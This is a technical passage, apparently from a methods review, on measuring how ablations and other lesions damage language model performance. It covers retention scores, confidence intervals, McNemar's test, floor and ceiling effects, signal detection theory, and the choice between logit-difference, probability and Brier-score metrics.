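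**A constant factor on errors** is a plausible rule when an answer takes many steps, each with a small chance of going wrong. Suppose a lesion raises the error rate per step from 1% to 4%. Accuracy on a five-step task falls from 95% to 82%, so errors grow 3.8-fold. Accuracy on a 50-step task falls from 61% to 13%, but errors grow only 2.2-fold because they can't exceed 100%. The rule works only while errors are rare. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, notes that a ratio of risks can predict impossible probabilities, as it did for task B, and gives different answers depending on whether we count the bad outcome or the good one.

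**A constant shift in log-odds** treats correct and wrong answers symmetrically and never predicts an accuracy outside 0 to 100%. If the margins in a task follow a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails), the log-odds of accuracy equal the mean margin divided by the spread. A lesion that lowers every margin by the same amount then lowers the log-odds equally on all tasks with the same spread. To support this rule, a researcher would have to measure the margins and show that the lesion shifts them about equally and that their spreads are similar across tasks.

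Huitfeldt and colleagues object that a constant shift in log-odds cannot result from individual items being susceptible or not. If equal shares of susceptible items gave tasks equal odds ratios, then either every other measure would also be equal or the lesion would have no effect. This objection does not apply to the margin model, because an item's susceptibility depends on its margin, and margins differ between tasks.

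With log-odds, the measured damage also depends on whether a benchmark reports its subtasks separately. For example, if one subtask falls from 95% to 80% and an equally large one falls from 60% to 24%, log-odds fall by 1.56 on each, ignoring guessing. But accuracy on the combined test falls from 77.5% to 52%, which lowers log-odds by only 1.16. Retention doesn't have this problem, because the retention of a combined test is a weighted average of the retentions of its parts.

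### Which rule fits damaged models?

Researchers could compare the rules by applying random lesions to a model and plotting its lesioned accuracy, p′, against its intact accuracy, p, for many sets of items. If a lesion lowers accuracy by a constant amount, the points lie on a line parallel to the diagonal. If it removes a constant share of accuracy, they lie on a line through the origin, and if it multiplies the error rate by a constant, they lie on a line through the top right corner. A constant shift in log-odds gives a curve that joins those two corners. The sets should have the same format and subject and differ only in difficulty, which researchers could measure by another model's accuracy. Otherwise, differences between the tasks will look like evidence about which rule fits.

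The closest existing evidence is Wang and Bagci's model of how above-chance retention declines with dose,

c(d) ≈ exp(−n × h(d)),

where h(d) is the strength of the damage at dose d, shared by all tasks, and n is the fragility of a particular task in a particular answer format. It explained 87–95% of the variance in log retention for random noise, zeroed weights and silenced neurons, and 74–88% for randomly removed layers. In this model, the logarithm of retention is proportional to the strength of the damage. If tasks A and B followed it, B would be 1.19 times as fragile as A. Damage twice as strong would leave retentions of 0.62 and 0.56. The gap between them would widen from 0.04 to 0.06, although the ratio of the fragilities would stay the same. When lesions differ in strength, it therefore makes more sense to compare logarithms of retention than retentions.

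The good fit supports measuring damage relative to the intact model, but not expecting equal retention on all tasks. Wang and Bagci tested that expectation on compressed models. They estimated overall damage from four tasks, then predicted accuracy on 12 others. Predictions that assumed the same proportional decline on every task were off by a median of 0.20 to 0.21, while predictions that used each task's fragility were off by 0.11 to 0.12. Nonspecific damage can therefore leave retention at 0.79 on one task and 0.60 on another.

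*Beyond receptive fields* (2026) gives a further reason for caution, from a much smaller network that labels the positions in a sequence. After blocks were cut out of the trained network, retention was 0.79 on the easiest version of the task and 0.28 on the hardest, as if hard versions relied more on those blocks. Networks retrained without the blocks had much higher retention, which changed relatively little with difficulty. The trained network had come to depend on the blocks for context it could mostly have obtained in other ways. Expressing losses relative to the intact model didn't remove the effect of this dependence.

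Above-chance retention is the best default of these measures for comparing lesions across tasks. It has a clear meaning, corrects for chance and doesn't depend on how a benchmark divides up its items. The main reason to report the log-odds as well is that retention changes little near a perfect score. If accuracy on an open task drops from 99% to 95%, retention is still 0.96, even though the model makes five times as many errors.

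### The standard error of a retention score

Retention divides one noisy number by another. Let x = a − g be the intact model's above-chance accuracy, y = a′ − g the lesioned model's, and R = y/x. If sampling error changes x by a small amount Δx and y by Δy, R changes by approximately

ΔR ≈ (Δy − RΔx)/x.

Taking the variance of both sides and then the square root gives

SE(R) ≈ √[Var(a′) + R²Var(a) − 2R Cov(a, a′)] / x.

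Here Var(a) = a(1 − a)/N for N items, and the covariance is zero if the intact and lesioned models answer independent samples of items. Statisticians call this approximation the delta method or Taylor method.

With 200 independent items for each model, task A gives

SE(R) ≈ √(0.00080 + 0.617 × 0.00024) / 0.70 = 0.044.

Now take a four-option task that falls from 40% to 33%. Its absolute loss is only 7 points and its retention is 0.08/0.15 = 0.53, so the lesion seems to have done much more harm than on task A. But the standard error is

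SE(R) ≈ √(0.00111 + 0.284 × 0.00120) / 0.15 = 0.25.

The 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 1.03, so the lesion may have destroyed nearly all of the ability or none of it. The noise in the accuracies is only slightly greater than on task A, but the researcher divides it by 0.15 instead of 0.70.

The approximation becomes unreliable when x is small. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) shows in simulations that delta-method intervals can contain the true ratio far less often than they should if the denominator is close to zero. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends the method only if the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its value. In the example, the standard error is 23% of the denominator (0.035/0.15), so the method is just about acceptable.

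An older method by the statistician Fieller works for any denominator. Its interval contains every value of R for which y − Rx does not differ significantly from zero. For the fall from 40% to 33%, the interval runs from 0.10 to 1.24. If the intact accuracy is not significantly above chance, the interval becomes infinite. Franz regards this as correct, since such data put no limit on the ratio.

The standard errors also show that the example of tasks A and B provides little evidence about which task suffered more. With 200 independent items per measurement, B's retention has a standard error of 0.07, and the 0.04 difference in retention between the tasks has a standard error of 0.09. The difference in log-odds is 0.95 with a standard error of 0.42, which is significant at the 5% level. A researcher could therefore report either no detectable difference or a significant one, depending on the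 scale, and a significance test is no basis for choosing between scales.

### Using the same items before and after

The intact and the lesioned model should answer the same items. Some items are easy for both models and others are hard for both, so much of the sampling error affects both accuracies equally and cancels in the difference.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When two models have about 50% accuracy, the difference between them must reach 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores which problems each model solved. Comparing the models problem by problem typically lowers this threshold to 8 points. Also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to 2 to 4 points by removing the randomness of individual answers, so this step only helps when the models sample their answers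 at random.

McNemar's test, from 1947, applies the same idea to right and wrong answers. Let b be the number of items that only the intact model gets right and c the number that only the lesioned model gets right. Items on which the models agree give no evidence about which model is better. If the lesion does no net harm, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, so b should be distributed like the number of heads in b + c fair coin tosses.

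Suppose the fall from 40% to 33% comes from 200 shared items, with b = 20 and c = 6. The probability of 20 or more heads in 26 tosses of a fair coin is 0.005. If we treated the two accuracies as independent, the 7-point difference would have a standard error of 4.8 points and would not be significant. Pairing also reduces the standard error of retention from 0.25 to 0.16. We can be confident that the lesion did harm, but we still know little about what share of the ability it removed.

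Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied a one-sided version of the test to models modified to run more efficiently. Storing some of Llama-3.1-8B's intermediate results at lower precision reduced its accuracy by 0.79 points over 25,282 items. The drop was about four standard errors, because pairing gave a standard error of 0.19 points instead of about 0.44. When they ran the unchanged model twice with the same command, rounding errors switched 1.3% of the items between right and wrong. A few items that flip after a lesion are therefore not evidence of damage, and c will rarely be exactly zero.

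McNemar's test can show whether a lesion harmed a single task, but not whether it harmed one task more than another. A significant result on task A and a non-significant one on task B do not show that the effects differ. To compare the tasks, researchers need an interval for the difference in retention, and a paired bootstrap is a convenient way to get one. They draw items from each task at random with replacement, keeping each item's intact and lesioned results together, then compute both retentions and take the difference. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, uses McNemar's test for accuracy and a paired bootstrap with 2,000 repetitions for a score that is not a simple count of correct answers. An ordinary bootstrap has the same weakness as the delta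 method when the intact model is close to chance.

### Several lesions of the same kind

Testing more items reduces only the error from sampling items. Another random lesion of the same size may hit more important parts of the model. Wang and Bagci found that two runs of the same random damage at the same dose differed in accuracy by a median of 0.117 on the same task and format. With their 300 items per task, item sampling alone would produce a median difference of at most about 0.03.

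If the differences between runs are roughly normal, a median of 0.117 implies a standard deviation of about 0.12 for a single run. The average of three runs, as Wang and Bagci used, then has a standard error of about 0.07, and ten runs would reduce it to 0.04. In *Beyond receptive fields*, results from cutting out blocks varied 6.7 times as much between random seeds as results from retraining. A bootstrap for random lesions should therefore resample the lesions as well as the items.

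A targeted lesion has no random seed, but the choice of target usually depends on a sample of text, and another sample might lead to different heads or neurons. Sample text also helps determine which weights to delete in pruning, so *Damage Predicts Recovery* repeats the pruning with three independently drawn samples. Lesion studies can repeat the search for the target in the same way.

### How accurate must the intact model be?

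When the intact model is close to chance, retention can take absurd values. If accuracy on a four-option task goes from 27% to 33% after a lesion, retention is 0.08/0.02 = 4. With 200 items this change is within sampling error, but one such value would dominate an average over ten tasks. Li and Subramani had the same problem when they tracked circuits through the training of a small model. They found their measure of necessity hard to interpret while the model's accuracy was around chance, which was most of the training.

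Researchers therefore exclude tasks that the intact model can barely do. Wang and Bagci require a normalised accuracy of at least 0.4, which means 40% on an open task, 55% with four options and 70% with two. On a four-option task at exactly 55%, a retention of 0.5 measured on 300 independent items per model has a standard error of about 0.11. To calibrate their doses, they used only tasks on which the intact model scored at least 0.3 above chance, but one exploratory comparison required only 0.05. For a four-option task just over that lower limit, the standard error of the denominator is about half the denominator itself, which violates Franz's rule. Wang and Bagci clipped retention to between 0 and 1 there and reported medians over models, so extreme values had little influence, but the scores of the weakest tasks must be mostly noise.

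For 200 items with two or four options, Franz's rule requires the intact model to score at least about 10 points above chance. Meeting this minimum makes the standard error of retention trustworthy, but the error can still be very large. For example, a four-option task that falls from 35% to 30% has a retention of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.37. A threshold like Wang and Bagci's 0.4 is more useful for comparing tasks.

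Researchers should set the threshold before looking at the lesioned scores. Franz warns that reporting only the ratios that turn out to have finite confidence intervals can make the true confidence level much lower than the stated one. Intact accuracy is also overestimated for tasks that barely pass, because some of them passed by luck, so a lesion will seem to have harmed them more than it did. Testing both the intact and lesioned models on new items removes this bias, as it does for lesions selected for their low scores.

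## What do floor and ceiling effects hide?

Requiring a minimum intact accuracy excludes tasks the intact model can barely do, but tasks it does almost perfectly can also distort the comparison. Near either end of the scale, a model's answers can get much worse while accuracy barely changes. Researchers call this a floor effect near chance and a ceiling effect near the maximum.

### Equal damage, unequal drops

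An item counts as correct if its answer margin is above zero. Suppose that the margins in a task follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is then

a = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A lesion that lowers every margin by half a standard deviation reduces accuracy to Φ(μ/σ − 0.5). The table shows the result for five open-answer tasks.

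| Intact accuracy | μ/σ | Lesioned accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 2.58 | 98.1% | 1.4 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 87.4% | 7.6 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 40.3% | 19.7 |
| 10% | −1.28 | 3.7% | 6.3 |
| 2% | −2.05 | 0.5% | 1.5 |

The same shift lowers accuracy by more than twice as many points on the 60% task as on the 95% task, because more items on the 60% task had margins just above zero. On the 99.5% task, it adds about three errors in 200 items, too few for McNemar's test to detect.

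Damage on a task near the ceiling can therefore lower accuracy only slightly at first. If the lesion on the 95% task grows in four steps of half a standard deviation each, accuracy falls by 8, 13, 18 and 20 points. A researcher who saw only the accuracies might conclude that the model didn't need whatever the first step removed, or that the later steps removed something more important.

When a task is near the floor, accuracy has little room to fall. If the intact model scores 27% on a four-option task, where chance is 25%, a lesion that destroys the whole ability lowers accuracy by only 2 points. If an earlier lesion has reduced accuracy to chance, a further lesion will look harmless whatever it does.

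Relative measures don't remove the distortion. In the table, the 95% task keeps 0.92 of its accuracy and the 60% task keeps 0.67. Log-odds reverse the order, falling by 1.01 on the 95% task and 0.80 on the 60% task. μ/σ falls equally on both tasks, and we can calculate it by applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracy (the probit transformation). But this only works if the margins are normally distributed and the lesion shifts them all by the same number of standard deviations.

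### Shifted margins and added noise

A lesion might instead make the margins noisier, raising some and lowering others. If it adds independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation τ, accuracy becomes

a′ = Φ(μ / √(σ² + τ²)).

With τ equal to σ, accuracy on the 95% task falls to 88%, almost the same as under the shift. But accuracy on the 60% task falls only to 57%, compared with 40% under the shift. The task near the ceiling now loses more points than the other, so nearly the same drop on one task can occur with very different drops on another.

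The results on individual items show which kind of damage has occurred. On the 60% task, the shift changes 20% of all items from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. The noise changes 14% from right to wrong and 11% from wrong to right. McNemar's test uses the counts of these two kinds of change, so a researcher who has run it already has the data to tell the shift from the noise.

With two options, noise pushes accuracy towards chance (50%), while a large enough shift pushes it below chance. Noise is therefore the more natural model of damage that only destroys information. With many possible answers, noise also acts partly as a shift. If every wrong answer's score changes at random, at least one is likely to rise a lot, so the highest wrong score tends to rise and the average margin falls.

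Wang and Bagci model random damage as noise in the margins. Under this assumption, an item that the intact model gets right stays correct as long as its margin exceeds the noise, so the outcome depends on the ratio of margin to noise. This would explain why accuracy holds up longer on tasks with wide margins. Lesioning a head that directly raises the score of the correct answer would probably act more like a shift in the margins than like noise.

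### How a floor can imitate a dissociation

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) gives an example using GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. In the copying task, the model reads four words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. In the arithmetic task, it adds two numbers between 1 and 20. The intact model scored 99.5% on copying and 0.0% on arithmetic.

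Huang used half of the copying items to find the five heads whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the correct word, then tested those heads on the other half. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for a random head, so the heads matter for copying.

Accuracy could not show whether the lesioned heads matter only for copying, because arithmetic accuracy was already zero before the lesion. Any lesion that reduced copying accuracy would have seemed to spare arithmetic. The log-probabilities of the arithmetic answers could still fall, and they fell by about 0.27 nats. The drops on the two tasks differed by 0.14 nats, which was weak evidence that the heads are specific to copying, since about 8% of random sets of five heads gave a difference at least as large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 items per task, the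 difference shrank to 0.06 nats, which 27% of random sets matched or exceeded.

In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, arithmetic accuracy was also zero, but the difference in log-probability was 0.49 nats, and none of the 1,000 random sets matched it. So an apparent dissociation from a task at the floor may be real, but we can't determine that from accuracy.

### More than two options

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study the perception of faint signals, extends the margin model to any number of options. It assumes that each option produces some amount of evidence and that the model chooses the option with the most. The evidence for each wrong option comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evidence for the correct option comes from the same distribution moved up by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). With k options, the probability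 of a correct answer is

P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density. The first factor is the density of the correct option's evidence at x, and the second is the probability that all k − 1 wrong options have less evidence than x. If d′ is 0, P is exactly 1/k, so chance needs no separate correction.

With two options, the integral simplifies to P = Φ(d′/√2), because the margin is the difference between two independent normal variables and has a standard deviation of √2. For more options, researchers can evaluate it numerically or look it up in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979), which covers 2 to 1,000 options.

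Suppose that a lesion reduces d′ from 2 to 1 on three tasks that differ only in the number of options.

| Options | Accuracy at d′ = 2 | Accuracy at d′ = 1 | Normalised accuracy at d′ = 2 | Normalised accuracy at d′ = 1 | Above-chance retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 76% | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 82% | 55% | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 67% | 34% | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

After the lesion, the evidence is equally strong on all three tasks, but normalised accuracy is 0.52 with two options and 0.40 with four. Retention also differs, so the lesion seems to do more harm to tasks with more options. The usual correction for guessing gives every task the same zero point and maximum, but if signal detection theory is right, it doesn't make the scores in between comparable.

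### Which model of guessing is plausible?

The usual correction assumes an all-or-none model, which suits questions where the language model either retrieves the fact or has no information about the answer. Some recall questions may be like this, such as naming the capital of an obscure country. Signal detection theory, which assumes graded evidence, better describes tasks like choosing the most plausible ending to a story, or questions where partial knowledge makes some options less likely.

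The two models of guessing are easy to compare in language models, because likelihood scoring ranks all the options. On a four-option task, researchers can take the items that the language model got wrong and count how often its second choice was correct. This should happen on 1/3 of those items if it was guessing blindly, and on 55% if it had graded evidence with a d′ of 1. A lesion could turn partial knowledge into blind guessing, so researchers should check both the intact and the lesioned model.

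Hacker and Ratcliff's integral for d′ assumes that the evidence for each wrong option is independent, which is doubtful if two of them are near-paraphrases. *Auditory Sketches*, a study of how well listeners recognise simplified sounds, notes that the standard method for several options also assumes no response bias, and uses a version that estimates a separate bias for each option. Researchers would need such a version, or a test with balanced answer positions, if a lesioned model is biased towards the letter A.

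The simple formula also gives every item the same d′, although benchmark questions vary in difficulty. Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, extend signal detection theory to items whose difficulty can't be measured physically and has to be estimated from the answers. They applied this method to face-perception tasks with visually impaired people. A lesion study using it would fit the answers of many models or many lesions together.

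Converting accuracy to d′ cannot recover differences that the accuracies don't show. In Hacker and Ratcliff's table for tasks with two options, an increase in accuracy from 60% to 61% raises d′ from 0.36 to 0.40, but an increase from 98% to 99% raises d′ from 2.90 to 3.29. Near the ceiling, a few errors therefore change d′ a lot, and a perfect score makes it infinite.

### Comparing whole dose curves

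A better way to avoid floor and ceiling effects is to lesion the model at several doses and plot accuracy against dose for each task. A small dose may reveal nothing about a task near the ceiling, and a large one may leave every task at chance, but accuracy on most tasks will pass through the middle of the scale at some dose in between.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies a mean lesion at seven doses, from 1% to 20% of attention heads. It plots absolute scores as well as changes from the intact model, so readers can see which small changes began near a limit. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) increases the number of zeroed heads by one at each step, from none to half of all heads, and draws five random sets for comparison each time.

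Researchers can summarise a curve by its half-dose, the dose at which above-chance retention falls to 0.5. If retention is 0.7 with 10% of heads removed and 0.4 with 20% removed, linear interpolation gives a half-dose of 16.7%. The half-dose doesn't depend on small differences near either limit, but it does depend on how wide the task's margins were. In the normal-margin model, it takes a shift of 1.71 standard deviations to halve accuracy on the 95% task, but only 0.78 on the 60% task. A lower half-dose for a targeted lesion is therefore not evidence that the task is localised in the targeted components until we know how much random damage it takes to halve retention on the same task.

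Wang and Bagci compare tasks at a common dose, the dose that halves the model's average score over all tasks and formats. This shows what each task loses from the same damage, but the most robust tasks may still be near the ceiling at that dose and the most fragile near chance. When they estimate fragility from whole curves, they discard points where retention is below 0.03 or above 0.97. Keeping only points between 0.10 and 0.90 made little difference. The typical correlation between the fragilities of tasks under different kinds of random damage was 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.89 for the wider range.

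The main drawback of testing several doses is the computation required. Wang and Bagci evaluated more than 1,100 combinations of model, damage, dose and repetition. Some lesions also have no natural dose. For example, a researcher who removes a single attention head can't remove more of it, but can instead reduce its output to 75%, 50% and 25% of its normal size.

When a larger dose means lesioning more heads from a ranked list, the heads added later are by design less relevant than the first ones, so the shape of the curve reflects the ranking as well as the margins. The drop might level off because the task has reached its floor or because no important heads remain on the list. Absolute scores help to separate these explanations, because a task whose accuracy levels off well above chance hasn't reached its floor.

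### Matching tasks on intact accuracy

Researchers can also choose items so that the intact model is equally accurate on every task, much as neuropsychologists match tests for difficulty. If two tasks both start at 70%, for example, they are equally far from the ceiling, and with the same answer format and number of options they are equally far from chance. Absolute and relative loss then rank the tasks in the same order.

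Tasks with the same accuracy can have very different margins. Suppose the intact model scores 80% on two open-answer tasks, and the margins have a standard deviation of 1 nat on task A and 4 nats on task B. A lesion that lowers every margin by 1 nat reduces accuracy to 44% on A but only to 72% on B. Wang and Bagci found that intact accuracy usually predicts robustness less well than the margin does, which suggests that this is a problem in practice.

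Matching can also discard most of a task's items. Suppose a task has 1,000 items and the intact model gets 950 right. To bring its accuracy down to 60%, the researcher can keep at most 125 items, including all 50 that the model got wrong. The remaining items are no longer typical of the task and may be unusual in other ways, such as having ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key.

With computer-generated tasks, researchers can adjust the difficulty instead of discarding items. In Wang and Bagci's arithmetic tasks, the model adds two, three or four numbers, so a researcher could use whichever version gives the right accuracy in the intact model. But a longer sum requires more steps, so the harder version may also depend on different parts of the model.

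### Treating scores at the limits as bounds

A third approach is to treat scores at the limits as censored. A perfect score then shows only that the underlying ability is at least high enough to reach the maximum. The Tobit model, introduced by the economist Tobin, assumes a normally distributed true score y* behind each observed score. If the test can only record values between a and b, the observed score is a when y* is below a, b when y* is above b, and y* itself in between. Scores between the limits contribute their probability density to the likelihood, and scores at a limit contribute the total probability that y* lies beyond it.

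Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, adapt this model to people who take a test before and after some change. Their version allows both tests to have limits and the two scores to be correlated, so it has the same structure as a comparison of an intact and a lesioned language model. They explain that treating capped scores as true scores underestimates the mean at a ceiling, overestimates it at a floor, and makes the scores look less variable than they are. The measured loss is therefore too small if the intact language model is at the ceiling and the lesioned one is not.

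A Tobit model needs many scores per condition, such as accuracies on dozens of school subjects, and can't be applied directly to single items marked right or wrong. A guessing model's scores also scatter on both sides of chance, so chance is not a hard floor. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* warns that the method requires the ability behind the scores to be continuous. It finds that the simplest Tobit models did not correct an analysis of change scores, and recommends choosing a measure without a floor or ceiling.

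A perfect score still gives a lower bound on true accuracy. If the intact model answers all 300 items of an open task correctly, we can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is at least 99.0%, which corresponds to a μ/σ of at least 2.33. If the lesioned model then scores 95%, its μ/σ is 1.64, so the lesion lowered the ratio by at least about 0.7 (ignoring sampling error in the lesioned score). A task that falls from 60% to 40% loses only 0.5 on this scale. If margins are normal, the lesion therefore had a larger effect on the task that lost 5 points than on the one that lost 20.

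*Robustness of statistical methods* distinguishes censoring, which replaces a value beyond the limit with the limit itself, from truncation, which discards the value. Leaving out tasks that fell to chance after a lesion is a form of truncation. It removes the tasks the lesion harmed most, and so underestimates the average loss. Excluding tasks based on their intact scores avoids this bias.

### Testing only the items that the intact model got right

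Lesion studies sometimes keep only the items that the intact model answers correctly, because a model can't lose knowledge that it never had. This selection gives every task the same intact accuracy of 100%, but it also puts every task at the ceiling, so any change in the answers can only lower the score.

The noise that reduced accuracy from 60% to 57% changed 14% of all items from right to wrong and 11% from wrong to right. A researcher who tests only the items that were right beforehand misses the second group and sees accuracy fall from 100% to 77%, a loss of 23 points instead of the 3 points lost over all items.

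This is an example of regression to the mean. When we select cases for high scores, some scored high partly by luck and tend to do worse the next time. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found the same pattern when comparing pairs of language models item by item. Accuracy mostly fell on items with high baseline accuracy and mostly rose on items with low baseline accuracy. Regression does not fully explain this, since the subjects that got worse differed between the pairs.

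*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) shows how misleading such selection can be. It reanalyses a benchmark that compares coding agents with and without packages of instructions called skills, using at most three runs per condition. In 58% of the 1,421 combinations of agent and task, every run without the skill failed, so the skill could not lower the score. In another 18%, every run without it succeeded, so one failure in three runs with the skill would look like a loss of 33 percentage points.

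A rule that decided whether to load a skill based on the score without it seemed to raise performance by 2 to 3 points. But the rule still seemed to gain 4 to 7 points when Zhang and Long shuffled the labels so that the skills had no effect. It had chosen and evaluated the cases using the same noisy scores. On runs not used to choose the cases, the improvement was not significant.

In lesion studies, the size of this bias depends on the answer format. Suppose that the intact model scores 80% on both a two-option task and a four-option task, that the all-or-none model holds, and that a lesion changes the guesses but removes no knowledge. On the two-option task, the intact model answers 80 of every 100 items correctly, 60 from knowledge and 20 by guessing. The lesioned model still answers the 60 correctly but guesses only 10 of the other 20 correctly, so it scores 70 out of those 80, or 87.5%.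 On the four-option task, where fewer of the correct answers were lucky guesses, it scores 93.75%. The apparent loss is twice as large on the two-option task, although the lesion removed no knowledge in either case.

Researchers can reduce the bias by selecting items with one version of each question and testing both models on another, such as one with the options in a different order. If the new order also changes the guesses, the intact model will score about 87.5% on the selected two-option items too, and the false loss disappears. A stricter selection also helps. In their analysis of capital cities, Wang and Bagci kept a country only if the intact model had answered all of its questions correctly, which made lucky guesses less likely to get a country selected.

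## Do logit differences and other continuous metrics solve the problem?

Accuracy only records whether an item's margin is above zero, so it may not reflect the damage a lesion does near a floor or ceiling. With likelihood scoring, researchers already have the logits behind every answer, so they can measure how far a lesion moved those logits instead of counting how many answers changed. This removes the threshold, but it doesn't put different tasks on one scale.

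### Four measures on one question

Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question is A. The intact model's logits are 4 for A, 2 for B, and 1 each for C and D, and we ignore all other tokens.

- The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. With B as the wrong answer, it is 4 − 2 = 2.
- The probability of the correct answer comes from the softmax function: e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e + e) = 0.81.
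- The log-probability is the natural logarithm of that probability, −0.21.
- The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Here it is 0.19² + 0.11² + 0.04² + 0.04² = 0.05. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 2.

The table shows what three different lesions would do to these measures.

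| Condition | Logits (A, B, C, D) | Logit difference | Log-probability | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | −0.21 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| A's logit falls by 1 | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | −0.49 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| B's logit rises by 1 | 4, 3, 1, 1 | 1 | −0.38 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| All logits halve | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

The model answers correctly in every row, so accuracy would show no damage. The logit difference shows the same damage from all three lesions because it leaves out C and D. By the other measures, halving the logits does the most harm and raising B's logit does the least.

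Log-probability and the Brier score have chance levels, just as accuracy does. A model that gives every option the same probability has a log-probability of −0.69 and a Brier score of 0.50 with two options, and −1.39 and 0.75 with four. A lesion that destroys an ability can therefore lower log-probability further on the task with more options.

A few extreme items can also affect the average log-probability more than the average Brier score. If a lesion reduces the probability of one correct answer from 0.5 to one in a million, the log-probability of that item falls by 13.1 nats, which lowers the average of a 100-item test by 0.13 nats. The Brier score can't rise by more than 2 on any item.

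### The case for the logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because of how a transformer computes its output. The logit difference between A and B is roughly

(u_A − u_B) · z / s,

where z is the residual stream after the last layer, u_A and u_B are the two tokens' rows in the output matrix, and s is the number by which the model divides the stream. Since z is a sum of the parts' outputs, the logit difference is also a sum, with one term for each part. A head that writes one unit in favour of A adds 1 to the difference whatever the other parts contribute, as long as s stays the same.

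Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. If a part of the model adds 2 to the correct answer's logit on two tasks, removing it could lower that answer's probability from 88% to 50% on one task but only from 99.9% to 99% on the other.

The sum only describes what each part writes directly to the output. Later layers also take a part's output as input, and their responses may not be additive. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge such exceptions but find that most effects are close to additive in logits.

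They also list flaws in each measure. Log-probability and probability saturate, meaning they stop rising once the model is nearly certain, so they have a ceiling effect even though they are continuous. For example, if a model chooses between two options with a logit difference of 10, a lesion that halves the difference lowers the log-probability by only 0.007 nats.

The same two measures lack specificity. In the name task, for example, the model should continue "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom lent his umbrella to" with "Anna". A head that raises the logits of all names equally makes "Anna" more probable, but it doesn't change the logit difference between "Anna" and "Tom". On multiple-choice tests, a lesion can cause the same problem by disrupting the answer format. Suppose the intact model gives 95% of its probability to the four option letters, and the lesioned model gives them only 10%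 but divides it among them in the same proportions. The log-probability of the correct letter falls by 2.25 nats, while all logit differences between letters stay the same.

The logit difference is a flawed measure because a drop in the wrong answer's logit can raise it. Heimersheim and Nanda are most concerned about experiments in which the unpatched model strongly prefers the wrong answer. Any patch that damages the model indiscriminately will weaken that preference, and so will appear to restore some of the ability.

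The average logit difference can hide the loss of a whole ability on a task that the intact model often fails. Suppose the intact model answers half the items of a four-option task correctly, with a logit difference of +3, and half incorrectly, with a difference of −3. A lesion that makes all logits equal reduces accuracy from 50% to 25%, but the average logit difference is 0 both before and after. Reporting the logit difference separately for items the intact model got right and items it got wrong would reveal the loss.

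*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that a lesion can raise or lower the logit difference. If a lesion removes one head that raises the difference and another that lowers it, the two changes may cancel. KL divergence doesn't have this problem, because it can't be negative.

Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend computing several metrics and checking the individual logits. If the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

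### Do the metrics give different results in practice?

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the metrics on GPT-2 XL (2019). They used 145 pairs of prompts about facts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". For each pair, they ran the model on the second prompt but replaced the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers with those from the first, at one token position at a time. The more this restored the first prompt's answer, the more important they considered that position.

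They then added up the effects over all layers and compared the last token of the subject with the tokens in its middle. The effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead of replacing it, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token mattered more by probability but less by logit difference. The results may differ because probability gives extra weight to the patches that bring the answer close to the top.

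Zhang and Nanda also found a floor effect in probability. They studied the name task in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified two heads that push against the correct name. In the corrupted run, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the opposing heads lowered it by 0.022, which wasn't enough to stand out from the other heads, but the same head was easy to detect with the logit difference.

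In these experiments, Zhang and Nanda restored activations to a corrupted run, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. They did not test the reverse, putting corrupted activations into a clean run. A lesion starts from the intact model, which usually gives the correct answer a high probability, so saturation near 1 is likely to matter more than the floor at 0.

A more recent comparison doesn't show a general advantage for the logit difference. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested circuits by replacing the signals on every connection outside the circuit, which amounts to a large lesion that should preserve performance on the task. For pairs of equal-sized circuits, they checked whether the circuit that scored higher on a metric also did better on new prompts. On most tasks, doing better meant reproducing more of the intact model's answers.

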